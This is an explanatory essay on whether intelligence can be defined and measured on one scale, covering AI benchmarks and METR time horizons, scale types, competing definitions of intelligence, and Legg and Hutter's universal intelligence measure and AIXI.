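# Defining and measuring intelligence on one scale, from simple systems to superintelligence

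## What a scale of intelligence is supposed to measure

A scale of intelligence is a rule for giving systems ranks or numbers according to how intelligent they are. IQ tests apply such a rule to people. Researchers have proposed much wider scales that would cover simple machines, animals, people and AI systems far more able than any person, but none is generally accepted. One reason is that people disagree about what intelligence is. Another is that, even with an agreed definition, it would take a good deal of argument to get from a test score to a conclusion about how intelligent the test-taker is.

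On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president of OpenAI, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed people. Such limits require a way to measure the gap.

Forecasters want a scale so that they can extend a trend or notice when it changes. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, for instance, fits curves to four measures of AI progress from 2023 onward to test whether progress has sped up. Many forecasters also rely on a chart from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It plots each model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* calls the chart a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a large synthesis of research on AI's capabilities and risks.

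Developers want to know how a new model compares with the last one and when a model is strong enough to need stricter safeguards. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let METR examine its internal data to find out how fast those models were improving. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, gave the reason in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the rate of progress determines how quickly the risks grow, and that policy makers have trouble judging that rate from outside because most of the research happens inside a few companies. A regulator with a scale could limit how fast models climb it. The regulator could also attach duties to a mark on the scale, such as outside testing for every model that scores above it, which is simpler and requires much less of the scale.

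### Benchmarks, models and a few loose terms

Most measurement of AI starts from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. In *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, Lizka Vaintrob describes the typical benchmark as a grab-bag of tasks with a rule such as "fraction completed". Her example is FrontierMath, 300 mathematics problems that most people would find very hard. A model that solves half of them scores 50%.

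A benchmark saturates when the best systems score so high on it that it no longer separates them, and this can happen quickly. *AI Models Are Getting Smarter. New Tests Are Racing to Catch Up* (Pillay, 2024) reports that the available models scored 2% on FrontierMath when Epoch AI announced it in November 2024, and that a month later OpenAI announced o3, which scored 25.2%. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the benchmarks of the GPT-2 and GPT-3 period were largely saturated by about the time of GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. He also says it would make little sense to run GPT-2 on most modern benchmarks. A system that scores zero on a test may still have abilities that the test is too hard to detect.

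When models saturate a test, researchers write a harder one, but its scores can't be compared directly with the old ones, so nobody can draw a long trend line through both. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains how METR got around this. No existing benchmark had questions easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for the models of 2025, so METR combined three sets of tasks, ranging from one-second steps in software development to research problems on which experts can make progress in eight hours. It then placed all the tasks on one scale according to how long human experts needed for them. This scale also reached its limit with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026 and which solved some of the hardest tasks. METR put its time horizon at about 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder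 to measure AI performance*, concludes that people knew the new model was better than its predecessors but could not say how much better.

The systems on these charts are language models, which developers build in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as writing a program or solving a problem, and training rewards good results, which makes the behaviour that led to them more likely. Pachocki says pretraining creates a model's latent abilities, and reinforcement learning is one of several ways to draw them out. Others are prompting (choosing the instructions well) and finetuning (further training on selected examples). Pachocki concedes that when a model reasons step by step before it answers, its capabilities rise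 drastically although it has become no better at predicting text. A low score can therefore reflect a weak model or a strong one that nobody has set up properly. For this reason, "capability" refers to what a system can do when properly prompted and equipped, not what it usually does.

People seem to have two points on the scale in mind, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI loosely means an AI roughly as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. Second Thoughts defines it by the job market, as an AI able to replace most workers, or at least most remote workers. Superintelligence loosely means an intellect far beyond people in nearly all domains. *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI* (Das, 2025) gives the newspaper definition, machines more intelligent than the smartest humans, while stricter definitions require a machine to surpass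 whole organisations of people. A machine could meet the newspaper definition and still fall far short of the stricter ones.

AGI and superintelligence are both levels, meaning named stages that a system reaches by meeting a stated criterion. An index is one number computed from many measurements. It gives every system a position, including those between two levels, but a reader can't tell from an index value of 150 what a model can do. Levels have clear criteria, but the distance from one to the next is unknown. Vaintrob would rather track milestones directly, and show how much models have improved by putting sample outputs side by side, than combine everything into one number. Levels and indexes can also be used together, as when a developer or regulator makes a particular index value the criterion for a level.

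### Order, equal steps and a true zero

The conclusions we can draw from intelligence scores depend on the kind of scale they form. The usual classification of scales comes from *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* by the psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946). A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had debated for seven years whether human sensation can be measured, and ended about as divided as it began. Stevens thought its members were really disagreeing about the meaning of "measurement". He defined it as assigning numerals to things according to rules, and pointed out that different rules produce different kinds of scale. We can identify the kind of scale by asking how much we can change the numbers before they stop being useful.

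On a nominal scale, such as the numbers on football shirts, the numbers are only names, so any two could be swapped. An ordinal scale gives only order. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals, where a higher number means a harder mineral, and one could replace all the numbers with others that kept the same order. An interval scale adds equal steps, so one can change only the size of the unit and the position of the zero. A ratio scale, such as length or weight, adds a true zero, so one can change only the unit.

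Temperature shows the difference between interval and ratio scales. The step from 10 °C to 20 °C is the same size as the step from 20 °C to 30 °C, and both are 18 degrees in Fahrenheit. But 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C, because the zero on the Celsius scale is a convention. In Fahrenheit, which has a different conventional zero, the same temperatures are 68 and 50 degrees. On the Kelvin scale, which starts from absolute zero, they are about 293 and 283, so the warmer one is about 3.5 per cent higher. Statisticians have long disputed the rules Stevens drew from his classification about which calculations are proper for which data (for example, Velleman and Wilkinson in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*), but the point about temperature does not depend on those rules.

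Claims about AI differ in the same way. Saying that one model is better than another requires only that the scale put them in order, while saying that progress is accelerating also requires that the scale's steps be equal. Suppose three successive models score 20, 40 and 60 on a test, so progress looks steady. Squaring the scores keeps the models in the same order but gives 400, 1,600 and 3,600, and progress seems to speed up. Taking square roots gives about 4.5, 6.3 and 7.7, and progress seems to slow down. If the original scores establish only an order, none of these three pictures is more correct than the others. So when Epoch AI reports that three of its four measures show faster progress, the finding is about AI itself only if a step on those measures is the same size at the bottom as at the top.

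Comparing rates of progress doesn't require a scale with a true zero. If a room warmed twice as fast today as yesterday, that is true in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. METR made the same kind of comparison in November 2026, in a passage quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. It concluded that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Such a comparison does require that equal steps on the scale represent equal gains in capability, which is already a demanding condition.

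"Twice as capable" also requires a scale with a true zero. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that, according to METR, AI was getting twice as good roughly every seven months. METR had found that the time horizon was doubling. Length of time has a true zero, so a two-hour task is twice as long as a one-hour task, but that doesn't necessarily mean a model that can do the longer task is twice as good.

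Some useful claims fall between the kinds, because people can often rank gaps that they can't measure. Most would agree that the gap in footballing ability between a schoolchild and an average professional is larger than the gap between that professional and a slightly better one, though nobody has a unit for either. A legal threshold such as "no model above this mark without safeguards" requires even less, only that the scale put models in the right order. The question Altman raised in a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), how much smarter than people AI should be allowed to become, is harder because answering it requires measuring a distance.

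Stevens wrote that psychologists usefully assess intelligence on ordinal scales that try to approximate interval scales. *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces a later version of his table, which lists raw test scores as ordinal and standard scores, the form in which IQ tests give their results, as interval with a question mark. Stevens thought psychologists could do without a true zero because the human attributes they study usually exist in an amount that is large compared with the differences between people, much as everyday temperatures are all far above absolute zero. That reasoning is fair for an IQ test, but it does not apply to a scale meant to start with very simple machines. Such a scale includes the region near zero, so whoever builds it has to decide what zero intelligence would be.

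### From the score to the thing people care about

Hardly anyone cares about a test percentage for its own sake, though it looks like a ratio scale. It has a true zero, when no answers are correct, and six correct answers are 1.5 times as many as four. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) separates two steps between a score and what people want to know, using the example of two people who score 6/10 and 4/10 on a maths test.

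The first step is to infer from a person's score their ability to answer questions of this sort, and luck can make that inference wrong. If the two people would get 60% and 40% right on an endless supply of such questions, a ten-question test would still put them in the wrong order about one time in eight, and would tie them about as often. A longer test makes this inference safer. The second step is to infer from that ability how good the person is at mathematics. Adding more questions of the same sort doesn't make this second inference safer, because it depends on the test's validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure.

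Both steps probably preserve order. As long as high scores tend to go with the ability, and the ability tends to go with being good at mathematics, the person with six correct answers is more likely to be the better mathematician. But the steps don't preserve the claim that this person is 50% better. If we add ten easy questions that both people answer correctly, the scores become 16/20 and 14/20, a difference of only 14%, though neither person's knowledge has changed. The ratio depends on which questions the setter chose, and so does the size of any gap. If a third person had scored 3/10, it would be just as odd to say that the distance between the first two people is twice the distance between the second and the third.

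Sometimes both steps are so short that the numbers carry over. Lewis points out that someone who runs 100 metres in 20 seconds is roughly half as fast as a professional sprinter, because a time over a short distance is very nearly what people mean by speed. In football, by contrast, a coach can time a player's sprint on a ratio scale, and running faster helps, but running twice as fast doesn't make someone twice as good a footballer.

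AI benchmarks mostly resemble the football case, and Lewis argues that current numerical indices of AI capability do too. Equal gains in score can differ in value, and the most valuable gains can fall anywhere on the scale. Almost all of an autopilot's value may lie in the last fraction of a per cent of reliability, since nobody would fly with one that gets the controls right only 99% of the time. A system for scientific discovery might change a field even if it succeeds once in a hundred attempts. Vaintrob makes a similar point about sudden gains. If a model's FrontierMath score jumps by 20 points, the model may have improved at mathematics generally, or it may have picked up one missing skill that 60 fairly similar problems required. Someone has to look at the problems to find out which, and the score adds little once they have.

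Her figures also show why the order is only *probably* preserved. FrontierMath later added a tier of especially hard problems, and she describes one system that solves about 40% of the ordinary problems and 20% of the hardest, and another that solves 60% and 5%. Which system is better at mathematics depends on how much the hard problems should count, and the scores don't determine that. People at least roughly agree on what the second step should arrive at for mathematics, but not for intelligence.

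## Why no definition of intelligence is agreed

Psychologists have tried several times to agree on a definition of intelligence. The first large attempt came in 1921, when the *Journal of Educational Psychology* asked leading American researchers what intelligence was and how best to measure it. Fourteen took part, and the psychologist Arthur Jensen complains in *The g Factor* (1998) that they produced fourteen definitions, hardly any two alike. Lewis Terman, who had produced the Stanford-Binet IQ test, named the power to think abstractly, and Edward Thorndike the power to give good responses "from the point of view of truth or fact". Another contributor said that the so-called general intelligence tests measured only the special intelligence that schools reward. Charles Spearman, a British pioneer of statistical research on mental tests, read the results and called intelligence "a word with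 so many meanings that finally it has none".

The disagreement may have been narrower than Spearman thought. In *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, Thorndike guessed that people would agree on about 90 per cent of cases if they sorted human behaviour by whether it depended mainly on intellect, character, skill or taste. He thought they would very seldom agree if they had to assign each behaviour entirely to one of these, because even a great scholar's achievement may owe something to eye muscles that make reading a pleasure. He therefore expected people to recognise intelligence in much the same places but still disagree about its definition, and he regarded definitions as practical tools.

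Sternberg and Detterman (1986), in *What Is Intelligence?*, put the 1921 questions to two dozen experts. Urbina and Dillon (2024), in *Intelligence*, report that the editors needed 55 categories, or combinations of categories, to classify the 24 definitions. They suspect that expert views had moved further apart since 1921. Sternberg and Kaufman (1998), in *Human Abilities*, emphasize instead that the abilities to learn and to adapt to one's surroundings were prominent both times. The 1986 group added metacognition, the ability to understand and control one's own thinking. Both accounts can be true, because experts can mention the same two attributes and still disagree about which one is essential.

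The closest thing to a joint declaration is "Mainstream Science on Intelligence", which Linda Gottfredson wrote and the *Wall Street Journal* printed in December 1994, during the controversy over *The Bell Curve*, a book about intelligence and class in America. Gottfredson sent it to 131 researchers, and 52 signed. It describes intelligence as a very general mental capability that involves, "among other things", reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, comprehending complex ideas and learning quickly and from experience. The words "among other things" made it easier to sign. People who disagreed about whether learning or reasoning is the core of intelligence could both accept the list, because it has no weights and no rule for judging a system that has only half of the items.

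In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) gathered 71 definitions: 18 from dictionaries and organisations, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. They found three recurring features. Intelligence belongs to an individual agent that interacts with an environment, it relates to success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. They combined these features to define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They concede that many of the 71 agree only when "suitably interpreted", and some are hard to fit even then. One of Thurstone's definitions is about inhibiting impulses before they turn into action, and Haggerty's lists faculties, from sensation to reasoning, without mentioning a goal.

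Surveys have gathered views on intelligence from larger groups of people. Starting in 2017, Dagmar Monett and Colin Lewis asked several hundred researchers and other professionals how far they agreed with various published definitions of human and machine intelligence. For *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025), Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues asked 303 researchers, from fields such as language technology, machine learning and neuroscience, which of ten briefly explained criteria were relevant to their own use of the word. They chose generalization most often (86%), followed by adaptability and reasoning (83% each). Fewer chose problem solving (74%), achieving goals (55%) or having a physical body (23%). Their choices hardly varied with field, occupation or career stage.

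That is much more agreement than the symposia produced, but part of it comes from the survey's format. Ticking a box is easy, and a respondent who ticks eight criteria out of ten has not said which ones a system could lack and still be intelligent. The answers were also split, in that people who chose generalization tended to choose adaptability too (a correlation of 0.45), while choosing reasoning was only weakly correlated with choosing either. 62% of the respondents thought that no existing test measures intelligence adequately.

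### Where the definitions divide

Some of the disagreement is only about wording. Most of the rest concerns four questions, and a person can answer any one of them without answering the others.

One disagreement is over whether intelligence lies in what a system does or in how it does it. Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) treats intelligence as the effect of capacities such as memory and reasoning, so a machine that got the same effect from capacities people lack would be just as intelligent. The psychologist Joseph Peterson, a contributor to the 1921 symposium, instead defined intelligence as a biological mechanism that combines many stimuli into one unified effect on behaviour. A good enough test can measure intelligence if it is a matter of behaviour, but if it is a matter of process, two systems with identical scores may differ in intelligence, and someone has to look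 inside them to find out.

Definitions also differ over whether intelligence is the skill a system already has or its capacity to gain more. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky defined it as the ability to solve hard problems, which is about present skill. Walter Dearborn defined it in 1921 as the capacity to learn or to profit by experience, and Herbert Woodrow as the capacity to acquire capacity. François Chollet's definition, influential in AI, is the efficiency with which a system learns new skills. Rosenbloom (2023), in *Defining and Exploring the Intelligence Space*, suggests separate names for the two abilities. "Immediate intelligence" is choosing the best action now, given what one senses, remembers and wants, and "cumulative intelligence" adds learning over a lifetime. On this account, a language model that finishes learning before anyone uses it only approximates cumulative intelligence.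 Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining Intelligence*, conclude that the evidence shows artificial achievement and expertise more than artificial intelligence. They were judging the systems of their time, but better performance on familiar tasks alone would not have changed their conclusion.

Researchers also disagree about what the word "intelligence" should apply to. Anne Anastasi tied intelligence to the abilities needed for survival and advancement in a particular culture, which makes sense only for people. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, argues that such human-centred definitions cannot support a fair comparison between people and AI. Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, want a definition that does not depend on any particular senses, environments, goals or hardware. Jensen accepted the word for comparisons between species,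 but wanted psychologists to stop using it for differences between people. He argued that all biologically normal members of a species share the neural structures and processes that make intelligent behaviour possible, and so have the same intelligence. In his view, they differ in particular abilities, which can be defined and measured one at a time. A single scale from insects through individual people to AI would combine comparisons between species with comparisons between people, which Jensen wanted to keep separate.

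Finally, definitions disagree on whether success at any goal counts, or only success at worthwhile ones. Sternberg has defined intelligence as skill in achieving whatever you want in life, within your social and cultural setting. Howard Gardner requires the problems solved or products made to be valued in some culture, and George Stoddard listed "social value" among seven marks of an intelligent activity. Sternberg and Kaufman show that cultures also differ widely on this point. Chewa adults in Zambia count cooperativeness and obedience as part of a child's intelligence, and the Zimbabwean word for intelligence, *ngware*, means being prudent and cautious, especially with other people. A skilled swindler is intelligent by Sternberg's definition but much less so by the Chewa standard. People who worry about dangerous AI need a definition in which any goal counts, because they want a scale to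 register systems that pursue harmful goals with great skill.

### Five hard cases

The philosopher Ned Block argued against purely behavioural definitions in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Suppose a judge tests a machine by exchanging typed messages with it for an hour. Only finitely many conversations fit into an hour, so programmers could in principle store all those in which the machine's side is sensible. After each message from the judge, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the whole exchange so far and types the next line. Its replies are as sensible as a person's, yet Block held that it has the intelligence of a toaster, and that any intelligence the replies display belongs to the programmers.

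Nobody could build Block's lookup machine. A conversation of 1,000 characters, drawn from 26 letters and a space, can take about 10^1431 forms. By Claude Shannon's estimate that English carries roughly one bit of information per letter, some 10^301 of these would read like English, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Block replied that a counterexample only has to be conceivable to refute a definition of what intelligence is. The numbers do matter for measurement, because any machine that could actually exist and hold such conversations would need a much more compact way of working out its replies. Good conversation therefore remains evidence of something more than lookup, even if it cannot define intelligence.

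The other cases are real or nearly real. A calculator does arithmetic better than any person. A chess engine beats every human player and can do nothing else. The expert who can form no new memories resembles the British musician Clive Wearing. After a brain infection in 1985, he could remember almost nothing for longer than about half a minute, but he could still play the piano and conduct a choir. A firm designs aircraft that none of its employees could design alone, and Rosenbloom counts an organisation as an agent in its own right.

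The table applies four definitions to these cases: Minsky's, Dearborn's, the one in the 1994 statement, and one from the AI researcher Pei Wang. Wang defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources", meaning that an intelligent system copes and improves although it never has enough knowledge or time.

| | Solving hard problems (Minsky) | Learning or profiting by experience (Dearborn) | Very general mental capability (1994 statement) | Adapting with too little knowledge and resources (Wang) |
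|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block's machine | Yes | No | Yes, judging by its answers; no, if "mental" refers to the process | No |
| Calculator | Yes, if arithmetic is hard | No | No | No |
| Chess engine | Yes | Only if it learned from games | No | Not if its program is fixed |
| Expert without new memories | Yes | Hardly | Mostly | Only within the span of a few moments |
| Firm | Yes | Yes | Depends on whether a firm has a mind | Yes |

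Some of these verdicts are open to dispute. Block's machine doesn't learn, but a judge couldn't tell. If the judge gives a name early on and asks for it 40 minutes later, the machine replies correctly, because its programmers stored only sensible conversations. Someone who defines learning by behaviour would have to say that the machine learned the name. DeepMind's AlphaZero became strong at chess by playing against itself, while older engines relied on rules that programmers wrote by hand, so one of two equally strong engines could meet Dearborn's definition while the other does not.

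People who define intelligence differently also rank systems differently, which matters more for a scale than where they draw the line between intelligent and unintelligent systems. A physics professor who can't form new memories is far more intelligent than a bright ten-year-old by Minsky's definition, which is based on skill, but far less intelligent by Dearborn's, which is based on learning. Anyone who puts both on one scale must first choose between skill and learning.

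### The argument that no definition can succeed

Many people conclude from cases like these that the search for a definition is hopeless. The argument runs as follows.

1. A definition of intelligence is adequate only if everything that is clearly intelligent meets it and nothing that is clearly unintelligent does.
2. The expert without new memories is clearly intelligent. The calculator and Block's machine clearly are not.
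3. If we define intelligence by skill, the calculator gets in. If we ask for broad skill, the calculator drops out, but a version of Block's machine that can talk about anything gets in. If we ask for learning, the expert drops out.
4. So any definition gets some clear case wrong, and none is adequate.

Step 4 claims more than step 3 supports, because step 3 looks at only three definitions. A longer definition, "broad skill that its owner acquired by learning", correctly includes the expert, who learned once, and excludes both machines. But if someone could assemble an exact copy of the expert's brain from raw materials, the copy would have learned nothing, so under this definition it would not be intelligent even though the original was. One can patch the definition again, and someone will find another case where it fails. This gives good reason to expect every definition to fail somewhere,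 but it doesn't prove that all of them must.

Even the seemingly clear cases are not equally clear to everyone. Højer and colleagues asked respondents which of a range of animals and machines they would call intelligent. Nearly all included humans, but only a minority included the language models of the day, which ranked between ants and amoebas. Opinions also change. Legg and Hutter point out that memory and arithmetic once counted as hallmarks of human intelligence, and that computers then reduced even chess largely to brute-force search. If people change their verdict on a case once they learn how a machine handles it, that verdict cannot be a fixed standard for testing definitions.

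The first premise is the easiest to give up. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap thought that when scientists replace an everyday concept with a precise one, the new concept should be similar to the old, exact, fruitful for research and as simple as the other requirements allow. It need not match the old concept everywhere. Biologists' concept of a fish excludes whales, which people had long called fish, and nobody considers it a failure for that. Chen uses Carnap's four criteria to judge definitions of intelligence. By that standard, a definition may get an occasional case wrong if it is useful enough to make up for the error, and critics have to show that a rival does better overall.

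### Stipulating a definition for a purpose

Wang takes this approach for AI. Wang grants that the field's working definitions each have value, but holds that they are not equivalent and are partly incompatible. Wang's criteria for a good working definition are close to Carnap's. It should draw a sharp boundary, stay near common usage, lead to fruitful research and be simple. Wang argues that "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources" meets these criteria well because it describes the conditions under which people always think, explains many features of human thought and gives AI research a definite object. Wang accepts that this definition excludes ordinary software, however well it works.

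The definition has a drawback, as the table shows. A system that already had the right answer to every question would not be intelligent, because it would have nothing to adapt to, yet it would impress most people. In a friendly reply, *Defining Artificial Intelligence* proposes giving somewhat more weight to success at tasks, because we consider it when we call animals and human experts intelligent.

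Stipulating a definition makes clear what one writer means, but nobody else has to adopt it. Two laboratories could both correctly announce that their models had passed human intelligence, one meaning skill and the other speed of learning. Rival definitions of AGI already cause this kind of confusion. Readers can cope if each laboratory states its definition and keeps to it, but they still cannot compare the two announcements on one scale.

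### Defining intelligence by its tests

In a 1923 magazine article called "Intelligence as the Tests Test It", the Harvard psychologist Edwin Boring tried to get around this disagreement by defining intelligence as what the tests test. Sternberg and Kaufman call this definition "empty and circular", and Urbina and Dillon describe it as half a joke. But Boring admitted that it was narrow and that psychologists would have done better to choose a more technical word, and he offered it only as a starting point until further observation allowed a broader definition. It is an operational definition, one that identifies a quantity with the procedure for measuring it. Its advantage is that everyone who gives the same test under the same conditions measures the same thing.

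The main problem with defining intelligence as whatever a test measures is that nobody can then ask whether the test is a good one, because it is valid by definition. Every new test also defines a new quantity, and deciding which tests are *intelligence* tests requires the idea of intelligence that the definition was meant to replace. Under this definition, a child who memorises the answer key becomes more intelligent, and a smaller version of Block's machine that stores only the answers to one test is as intelligent as that test allows. Developers of AI systems constantly face this problem, because questions from a published benchmark may end up in the next model's training text.

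Jensen (1994) denied that Boring's formula solves the problem, and preferred to define particular abilities operationally and leave out the word "intelligence". For Jensen, something a person does shows an ability if the person can repeat it more reliably than chance would allow, if it can be scored against an objective standard, and if it has some generality. A researcher can list abilities this way without saying which of them make up intelligence. This suits a psychologist who studies differences between people, but it does not help a regulator who wants a single threshold, because somebody still has to choose and weight the abilities.

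In *Can we define Intelligence?*, a discussion published by Haier, Flynn and Sternberg (2016), James Flynn thought Jensen was wrong to reject the concept of intelligence. He argued that science needs a measured quantity to check whether IQ scores predict results at school and at work, but also a more general definition of intelligence, so that researchers can say when the measured quantity has missed something. Thorndike had written in 1921 that the value of a test score depends on how well it predicts a person's performance on other intellectual tasks. He thought a 12-year-old's score would predict success at book-learning rather well and thinking about machines, crops or merchandise less well, and he suspected it would do worse still for dealing with people.

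### Measuring first and defining later

Physicists measured temperature for about two centuries before they had a satisfactory theory of what it is, as the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang describes in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). This history is a strong reason to think that researchers can study intelligence scientifically before they have a definition.

Early investigators of temperature faced a circular problem. To check that mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter, they needed to know the true temperature, which required a thermometer already known to be right. They started with the sense of touch. Instruments without a numbered scale, which showed only whether one thing was hotter than another, mostly agreed with touch, so people came to trust them. Before long people trusted them over touch, because lukewarm water feels cold to a hand that has been in hot water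 and warm to one that has been in cold, while the instrument gives a single reading. Fixed points for the scale came next and took a surprising amount of work, because the boiling temperature of water varies with the air pressure and even with the vessel. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault compared types of thermometer without assuming that any was correct, by checking whether instruments of the same type agreed with one another at every temperature. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass did not, and air thermometers did much better. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, tied temperature to the theory of heat only after that. At each stage people used an imperfect standard to build a better one, then used the new one to correct the old.

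On this view, the decision to stop counting arithmetic and chess as signs of intelligence seems less like an unfair change of standard. People once took skill at chess as a sign of general ability because the two seemed to go together in humans. When machines played chess well without general ability, people changed what they counted as a sign, much as investigators stopped trusting touch after the experiment with the bowls.

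The comparison is weaker in other respects. Regnault could get thermometers to agree by choosing better ones, because they all measured one quantity. Tests of mental ability agree fairly well when people take them. Thorndike noted that the correlations between different kinds of test are never perfect, but high enough to be useful. For systems as different as a calculator, a chess engine, a firm and a person, however, the ranking changes completely with the test, and a better arithmetic test wouldn't bring its ranking closer to that of a conversation test. Developers also train models to do well on the tests that their customers and rivals watch, a problem that doesn't arise when measuring the temperature of water. Anyone who wants to measure intelligence before defining it can still use Regnault's question and check whether tests that different people built independently rank the same systems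 in the same order.

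## Intelligence as success across many environments

Legg and Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Measuring it requires deciding which environments to include, how to define success in each, and how to combine the results. *Universal Intelligence* specifies all three in one formula, which assigns a number to any system that can receive signals and act on them, from a program that acts at random to an ideal agent that no other agent can outscore.

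### Building the formula

In each cycle, the environment produces an observation and a reward, a number from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. Legg and Hutter's example is a game with two 50-cent coins. The player guesses how many will land heads and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best plan is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good player will notice after some rounds and switch to another number. An agent π is any rule that gives the probability of each next action after everything that has happened so far. An environment μ is a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward. What goes on inside the agent doesn't matter, so π could be a program or a person pushing buttons.

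V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ. Totals can mislead because agents succeed at different speeds. One agent might quickly learn to get 0.9 in every cycle, while another explores for 80 cycles, averaging 0.2, and then gets 1.0 in every cycle. After 100 cycles the first has 90 and the second 36, but after cycle 640 the second is ahead. AI researchers usually handle this by discounting later rewards at a fixed rate. This requires choosing a rate, and any fixed rate limits how far ahead the agent needs to look. Looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. Legg and Hutter avoid the choice by admitting only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. One environment might give half a point in the first cycle, a quarter in the second and so on, while another gives most of its reward late.

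They take the "wide range of environments" to be all computable ones, meaning those whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. These include environments with chance in them, because a program can calculate that a fair coin lands heads half the time even though nobody can predict each toss. No known law of physics falls outside this class, so it also includes worlds very like ours.

The class of environments is infinite, so they can't all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter favor simpler environments, giving each environment μ the weight 2^(−K(μ)). K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces μ, so each extra bit halves the weight. A string of a trillion zeros has a very short program, while a random string of the same length almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself. K is also the limit on how far a string can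 be compressed, so some researchers use compression as a test of intelligence.

The preference for simple environments comes from Occam's razor, the principle of choosing the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An IQ test may ask for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces these four numbers and continues with 58. Legg and Hutter think that an intelligent agent in an unfamiliar environment should likewise bet on simple rules, and that a measure of intelligence should reward this bet on average.

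Putting the pieces together gives the agent's universal intelligence, Υ (the Greek letter upsilon):

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ.

The weights add up to at most 1, and so does the reward in each environment, so Υ lies between 0 and 1. Unlike an IQ score, Υ does not compare the agent with a population.

### From the random agent to AIXI

An agent that acts at random scores low because it does well only where almost any action is rewarded. IBM's Deep Blue is superb at chess, but chess has a tiny weight because its rules take a fairly long program to specify, and Deep Blue is useless in other environments. Legg and Hutter place a crude learner above both. It keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed, and takes the action with the best record 90% of the time and a random action otherwise. Nearly every environment has some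 regularity that such a learner can exploit.

One can improve the learner in steps. The basic learner fails when reward comes only for doing the opposite of its previous action, because its table doesn't record that far back, but a version that remembers two cycles succeeds. Both versions fail on a playground slide. Resting at the bottom gives a small reward every cycle, while climbing gives nothing at first, and then sliding down gives sixteen times the reward of one cycle of rest. A version that also adds up its next two expected rewards will climb. Each version generalises the one before it, so it generally scores higher.

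AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had already defined, is at the top of the scale. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, with the weights 2^(−K(μ)) as its starting probabilities. It revises these probabilities as observations come in, and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward. The formula for Υ adds up this same expected reward, so no agent can have a higher Υ. Nobody can build AIXI, because nobody can compute K exactly and the calculation would be hopelessly long even with K, but it still gives the scale a definite maximum. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use the same continuum in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, to place AGI and superintelligence below this universal endpoint.

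Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that no agent can score exactly 0 or 1, because some environments give the full reward whatever the agent does and others give none. The lowest score belongs to a version of AIXI that tries to get as little reward as possible, which is as hard as getting a lot. A random agent therefore scores between the extremes, and with a suitably symmetrical weighting it scores exactly one half. A scale that includes very simple machines could treat the random agent's score as zero intelligence, with lower scores indicating skill at avoiding reward.

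Legg and Hutter were unsure how well people would score on their measure. A person would spot the pattern in very simple environments, but much of the human brain is specialised for human senses, so they thought people might not score much higher than some learning programs.

### What the score depends on

The length of a program depends on the programming language, so Legg and Hutter's formula needs a fixed language, or more exactly a fixed universal computer, which they call the reference machine. Suppose that agent A earns 1 in environment X and 0 in environment Y, while agent B earns 0.5 in X and 1 in Y. On one reference machine the shortest program for X has 2 bits and the one for Y has 6, so the weights are 1/4 and 1/64. On another machine the lengths are swapped. A scores higher on the first machine, and B scores higher on the second.

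| | Reward in X | Reward in Y | Score if K(X) = 2 and K(Y) = 6 | Score if K(X) = 6 and K(Y) = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.016 |
| Agent B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.26 |

The order reverses, although neither agent has changed. A wins only if X has more than twice the weight of Y, so the program for Y must be more than one bit longer than the program for X.

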